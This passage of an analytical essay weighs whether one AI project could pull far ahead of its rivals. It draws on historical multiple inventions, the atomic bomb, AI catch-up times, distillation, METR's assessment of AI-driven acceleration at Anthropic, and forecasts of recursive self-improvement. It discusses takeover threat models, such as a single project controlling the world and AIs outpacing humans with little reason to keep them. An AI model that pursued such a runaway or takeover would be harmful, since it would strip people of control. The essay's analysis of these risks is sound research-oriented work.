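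| Specialisation | Firms do different jobs and need one another | One system can do nearly everything, including making its own tools | The leader needs suppliers until its AI can replace them |
| Concentration of power | Many owners, though people without AI may lose out | One project could control the world | Moderate at first, then possibly extreme |
| Stopping one project | Causes a short delay | Could prevent the runaway or change who controls it | Matters little early on and a great deal near the threshold |

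The distributed account and the mixed view make the same predictions until a project gets close to the threshold. Small gaps between today's AI developers are therefore evidence against one project having already pulled far ahead, but they don't rule out one doing so later.

The accounts also differ on how much power is enough to worry about. According to Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano accepts that a major country could pull ahead of the others technologically and win a war easily, but doubts that a company could. Kokotajlo replies that a company wouldn't need to fight a government if it could take one over through lobbying and activism, with AI making both more effective.

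Having many AI projects wouldn't necessarily protect people. Yudkowsky pointed out to Hanson that even if no AI gets far ahead of the others, they could all get far ahead of humans and have little reason to keep us around. Hanson answered that AIs would need laws and property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and that exterminating humans would threaten those institutions. His answer is less convincing once humans own little that AIs need, because institutions have often protected their members while excluding everyone else.

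Stopping one project might achieve little even if the project-centred account is right. If the runner-up is three months behind and working on the same idea, shutting down the leader delays the runaway by about three months and changes who controls it. Stopping a project would prevent the runaway only if no other project could replace it.

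## Do inventions and AI advances depend on particular projects?

People often invent the same thing separately, so we can often check whether one inventor can replace another. Newton and Leibniz both worked out calculus. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the same patent office on the same day in 1876. Charles Darwin was still writing up natural selection when Alfred Russel Wallace sent him a short essay with much the same theory.

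### Inventions that happened twice

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases like these. They argued that an invention needs able people and a culture that already has its parts. Any large population produces able people, so once the parts exist, somebody will combine them. For example, a society with boats and steam engines will get steamboats whether or not Robert Fulton is born.

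Another sociologist, Robert Merton, went further in 1961. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 repeated discoveries in detail, and he argued that repetition is the normal pattern. He thought most discoveries with a single discoverer would have had a second if the news hadn't stopped other people from finishing their work. Scientists behave as if this were true, rushing to publish for fear that someone will beat them. Merton still left room for genius. Other people also made at least 32 of Lord Kelvin's discoveries, but it took many scientists to do so.

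Merton's claim is hard to refute. Repeated discoveries support it, and unrepeated ones count as discoveries that would have been repeated given the chance. There is also no list of discoveries that people could have made but didn't. In 1963, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price illustrated why this matters by imagining 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one of 1,000 apples. Some would grab the same apple by chance, leaving other apples untaken.

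| People who find it | Apples, out of 1,000 | Merton and Barber's cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | no record |
| 1 | 368 | not counted |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 or more | 4 | 17 |

Chance fits Merton's figures well except in the last row, where some discoveries were evidently much easier to reach than others. But in Price's orchard, more than a third of the apples go untouched, and more than half of the rest have only one finder. The same record of repeats is therefore compatible with people missing many discoveries that were within reach. Those discoveries can still be made later, but that may take a long time. John Kay's flying shuttle, which he patented in 1733, needed little more than wood and string, and weavers had worked without one for thousands of years.

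Critics also object that the lists are too loose about what counts as the same discovery or invention. The economist Jacob Schmookler complained that Ogburn and Thomas grouped different devices under one name and counted them as the same invention. Thomas Kuhn examined the conservation of energy, which a dozen people are supposed to have discovered between 1830 and 1850, and found that no two of them meant quite the same thing.

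Many of the discoverers had also read the same books. Darwin and Wallace both got a crucial idea from Malthus, and people still dispute whether Bell saw Gray's papers. Shared sources don't weaken the claim that one European could have replaced another, but they make these cases poor evidence about a civilisation with different books.

Gregor Mendel's case is a cleaner test because almost everybody ignored the laws of heredity he published in 1866, so his paper didn't stop others from discovering them independently. Three botanists reported the same results in 1900, which means the discovery didn't depend on Mendel, but others took 34 years longer to make it.

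*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by Pierre Azoulay and colleagues, comes closer to an experiment. It looks at what happened after 452 leading life scientists died young or in mid-career. Their collaborators published less, but outsiders moved into the field and published about 8% more, and within five years these newcomers had made up for the loss. This is good evidence that a modern field can do without its leading scientists, but weaker evidence about fields that barely exist yet, where there may be no outsiders ready to move in.

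### The bomb could have come later

A single inventor is easy to replace, but some advances, most obviously the atomic bomb, need a project so large that very few organisations could attempt it.

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. Within months, physicists in Paris and New York had found that splitting uranium releases spare neutrons, which made a chain reaction look possible. By 1943 the United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan had all started some kind of bomb research, so the idea didn't depend on any one group.

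The date of the first atomic bomb did depend on one group. The American project cost about $2 billion and employed around 130,000 people at its peak, most of them building and running plants to make enriched uranium and plutonium. Fear of a German bomb drove the spending, although the German effort never got far. Without the war, the first test could plausibly have come in the 1950s.

The Soviet Union followed in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Soviet spies had saved their country time by stealing the American plutonium design, but the most useful secret was that a bomb would work, which the bombing of Hiroshima had revealed to everyone. America's four-year monopoly on the bomb fell well short of the decisive advantage that Bostrom describes, partly because it still had only about 50 bombs in 1948.

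A project can matter a great deal even if others would eventually have produced the same invention. The Manhattan Project determined when the atomic bomb was first built, and that timing determined which country had it in 1945 and which cities it destroyed.

### How long do AI rivals take to catch up?

AI laboratories look more like the Manhattan Project than like Bell's workshop, because they need equipment that few organisations can afford. But their rivals have caught up much faster than the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb.

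OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no rival clearly matched it for about a year. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek matched o1 on mathematics with R1, an open-weight model that anyone could download and run. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. This case would fit on Ogburn and Thomas's list, with the usual caveat about shared sources, because o1's release had already shown that the approach worked.

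In late 2025, the research group Epoch AI used its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score, to estimate that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. By a similar calculation, Chinese models had been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023.

These gaps may understate the real ones, because developers can train their models for well-known tests. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) avoided this by using new research tasks that were kept secret. It tested twenty models, including three Chinese ones (GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and Kimi K2.5), none of which was at the frontier when it came out. The frontier models came from more than one American company and all lie close to the same trend line, which became much steeper in December 2025.

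### Copying by distillation

A rival can also catch up by distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of a better one. DeepSeek tested this when it published R1. A mid-sized model trained by trial and error scored 47% on a hard mathematics exam, while the same starting model trained on R1's worked answers scored 73%. Distillation gave a much better result with far less computing, at least for a model smaller than the one it copies.

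In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web. Sources disagree about how much this helped. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). Two people who know the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Neither side gave a measurement, and both have an interest in the answer.

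If the official is right, short catch-up times support the distributed account less than they seem to. A company that learns from the leader's answers hasn't shown that it could have matched the leader alone. It also can't distil a model it can't access, so the leader could lengthen the gap by keeping its best system private. If the other two are right, keeping it private would make less difference.

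### Chips and people

Computing power is much more concentrated than ideas are. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, presents data on about 500 large AI computing clusters. The United States had roughly 75% of the clusters' total performance and China 15%. The share held by companies, rather than governments or universities, had doubled from 40% in 2019 to 80%. These percentages are approximate because the dataset covers only a fraction of the world's AI computers.

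A chip shortage seems to hold rivals back. The Chinese company Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, has used Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. It expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times (2026).

But no single AI laboratory controls the supply of chips. Nvidia designs most of them, a Taiwanese company manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and one Dutch company makes the machines that print their finest features. Google supplies chips to Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Google's own. The concentration of chip supply helps a few AI companies stay ahead of the rest, but it doesn't help any one of them pull ahead of the other leaders.

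Skilled people are scarce too, and in 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers more than $100 million to join it. But when people move, they take what they know with them. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer had eight authors, all of whom had left Google by 2023. DeepSeek managed with mostly home-grown staff. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found that more than half of its researchers had never left China to study or work.

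### The models nobody outside can use

Catch-up times are usually measured between public releases, but laboratories finish models before they release them. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by August 2022, seven months before releasing it. A rival that matched it a year after release was therefore 19 months behind, unless the rival also had a better model it hadn't released. Outsiders can't measure the true gap because they can't compare unreleased models.

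The difference affects how fast progress appears to be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can argue that they made one jump and otherwise kept to the old pace. He thinks that argument fails once the unreleased models go on the chart. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.)

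METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had rare access to this private evidence. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026, interviewing researchers and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing and AI use. METR reported the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that about 80% of the current speed-up came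 from AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

When METR included models from every developer, the speed-up fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. A reader who favours the project-centred account might instead think that Anthropic is pulling ahead. We can't tell from these figures which explanation is right, because METR had no comparable access to the other companies' unreleased models for this assessment.

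Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. This makes the conclusion harder to check. It is also weak evidence that rivals could copy the work, since a company would have little reason to hide results its rivals couldn't use.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes Anthropic's own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation must be a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it might imminently meet this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) similarly found it plausible that the company's July models had crossed an early warning threshold,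 but agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from them was low. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the review.

Still, METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers saw early signs that this might change.

### An experiment on research judgement

Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal experiment directly tests one part of research that they call experimental taste, which is the ability to choose good experiments for a given problem and draw the right conclusions from them.

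The study used eight open-ended tasks, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. The system being tested acted as the researcher. It described each experiment in words, and a separate AI, the same one every time, wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. This kept programming skill from affecting the result. Each attempt could use one high-end chip for 40 hours of computing, within an overall limit of 120 hours.

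Twenty-four human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, attempted the tasks under the same rules. Each got paid time to read up on the field first, and none could use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. A model that reached that score in half the computing time got a multiplier of 2.

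The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4 had scored 0.03. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

If the newer rate continues, the same delay will leave a rival much further behind. A model seven months behind the leader would have about 70% of the leader's multiplier at the older rate, but about 20% at the newer one.

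Other results from the experiment are less dramatic:

- The quality of the final answers showed no acceleration. It doubled every 14.6 months throughout, so recent models reach a given result much sooner but don't get correspondingly further.
- None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the literature. Most of the more efficient runs combined known methods, as most inventions do. But none of the human submissions contained a new component either.
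- When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, to make them more like real research, the multiplier of an earlier model fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, this drop wasn't statistically significant.
- The best human attempts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored smaller improvements. The AI model Fable 5.1 rarely checked.

The tasks were also small and easy to score, and the models didn't have to decide which problems were worth solving. They seem to be worse at choosing problems. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models write research proposals from the literature up to 2025,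 then compared them with what scientists published in 2026. The models often picked the right general direction but did much worse on the specific approach. But agreeing with other researchers isn't the same as being right, and a truly original proposal would do badly on both tests.

TasteVal is relevant to the two accounts because it tested models that companies had released, so a laboratory's competitors can buy the same help with their experiments. An attempt with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

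### A forecast that moved in three months

The AI Futures Project has been comparing its *AI 2027* scenario with events. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later revised this to 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts had hardly changed.

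Then METR published its assessment. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published a new forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* and called the assessment the biggest single reason for it. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than work without it. Previously, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

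Their calculation starts from how much of the speed-up AI caused. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. They use this figure, which would put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. They then extended several trends, including how much Anthropic's staff think AI helps them and how much of the company's research is automated. Most of these trends point to some time between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

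They also kept only the simulated histories from their full model that matched METR's estimate. Those had a median date of February 2027. But in August, a speed-up this large by November had less than a 4% chance in the most aggressive version of the model. With a mismatch this large, either the model or the measurement could be wrong, and the measurement is very uncertain. METR wouldn't be surprised if overall progress were only 1.3 times as fast. AI's part would then be about 1.24, within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

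The methods also share much of their evidence, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Several use figures from Anthropic, and METR's estimate relies on benchmarks that are becoming too easy for the best models, which makes those models hard to tell apart. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' research abilities are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Lifland and colleagues admit that they wrote quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt any would overturn the main conclusion.

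TasteVal gives some separate support. Putting its three-month doubling time into an earlier version of the group's model raises the chance of a runaway driven by research taste alone from 51% to 88% and moves the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes taste improves as fast in a giant laboratory as it did on their small tasks.

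An AI system that can replace human researchers would be close to the threshold in the mixed view. Yet Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for such a system, and perhaps the system itself. Their forecast is therefore much more definite about when runaway research will begin than about whether one project will keep the results.

### More code, few extra products

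Outside the laboratories, the effects of AI have been slower to appear. In a study reported by MIT Sloan in September 2026, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI tools raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match.

This happens when a tool speeds up one step of a longer job. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the work of releasing a program. Making that part 2.8 times as fast shortens the whole job by 23%, which allows 30% more releases. People still have to decide what to build, check it and persuade somebody to use it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, another 2026 study, followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output. The number of code changes they proposed doubled, and the share they later had to undo didn't rise, but more changes don't automatically make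 a better product.

AI laboratories have fewer such delays. They can test an improvement to a model by running it, and they are the first users of their own models. That could explain why METR found a doubling at Anthropic while the wider software industry gained much less, although benchmark scores and software releases measure different things.

A gap of this kind slightly favours the project-centred account, on which a laboratory can speed up while the world around it hardly changes. But slow adoption is also normal for a technology that many firms supply. Factories took about forty years to reorganise around electric motors, though no single power company was about to dominate the world.

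### Debate inside a single model

Evans and colleagues took their evidence of debate inside reasoning models from experiments by Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), a team that included Evans. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, that team studied the text that reasoning models produce while they work on a problem.

The team gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models, including close relatives of both. Another AI then looked for signs of conversation in the working, such as questions followed by answers, changes of viewpoint, disagreements and reconciliations. After adjusting for the greater length of R1's working, it was about 35 percentage points more likely than that of its ordinary relative to contain questions and answers, and 21 points more likely to contain changes of viewpoint. R1's working also showed more of these signs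 on harder problems.

This correlation could be a matter of style, so the team intervened in a smaller relative of R1. They found a pattern of internal activity that goes with expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!", and strengthened it while the model solved number puzzles. One puzzle was to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, which can be done with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy on 1,024 puzzles rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. Suppressing the pattern lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

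The intervention shows that this pattern matters, but it is weaker evidence that conversation does. Strengthening the pattern also made the model check its work far more often, which would help even in a monologue. A randomly chosen conversational pattern outperformed a random non-conversational one by only about 4 percentage points.

In a third experiment, the team trained a small model by rewarding only correct answers in the right format. Questions and disagreements became more common even though the team didn't reward them. The team also trained some models first on written dialogues, and others first on monologues that reached the same correct answers. After 40 rounds of further training, one model reached 38% accuracy if it had started with dialogues and 28% if it had started with monologues. Another small model reached 40% and 18%, respectively, after 150 rounds. This is the best evidence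 that a conversational structure helps a model learn, but the models were tiny by current standards and the main task was arithmetic.

None of this bears much on whether progress depends on one project, because one company made the model that produces all the voices in R1's reasoning. Kim and colleagues don't take a position on whether this reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's imitation of a discussion.

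A more relevant experiment would compare a team of models from five rival companies with a team of five copies of the best model, giving both teams the same computing power. If the mixed team still won by a wide margin, even the company with the best model would gain from access to its rivals' systems. If the copies did as well, one company could get all the benefits of debate on its own.

### What would count against each account

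So far, the evidence on leads and copying fits the distributed account better. Rivals match a new public ability within months, several companies have models near the frontier, and even the leaders depend on other firms for chips. The account is weaker in its claim that many projects are involved, because a few companies with enormous computing budgets do most of the work at the frontier. No particular company may be indispensable, but only a few others could take its place.

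The project-centred account correctly predicted that AI would speed up AI research inside a laboratory well before the rest of the economy changed much. Its central prediction, that one project will then leave the others behind, hasn't publicly come true, and nobody outside the companies knows whether this has begun to happen privately. Distillation is further evidence against Yudkowsky's expectation that rival systems would be too different to share improvements.

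Competition, at least, works much as Vinge expected. ABC News reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) that Anthropic doubled its pace while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for slower development.

The strongest evidence against the distributed account would be a growing lead, over several generations, of one company's unreleased models over the runner-up's, even though the runner-up had plenty of chips and could buy the leader's older systems. This evidence would be especially strong if the leader stopped selling its best models and the lost income did not make it fall behind. A lead in public models would be weaker evidence, because companies choose when to release them.

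The strongest evidence against the project-centred account would be a laboratory that fully automated its research and still couldn't pull ahead of its competitors. If a second company did the same a few months later, and a year after that its systems could do nearly everything the leader's could, fast self-improvement would have failed to produce a runaway project. The comparison would have to measure ability as well as time, since the gap in ability can grow even as the number of months between the two companies shrinks. If the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is right, this test could come quite soon.
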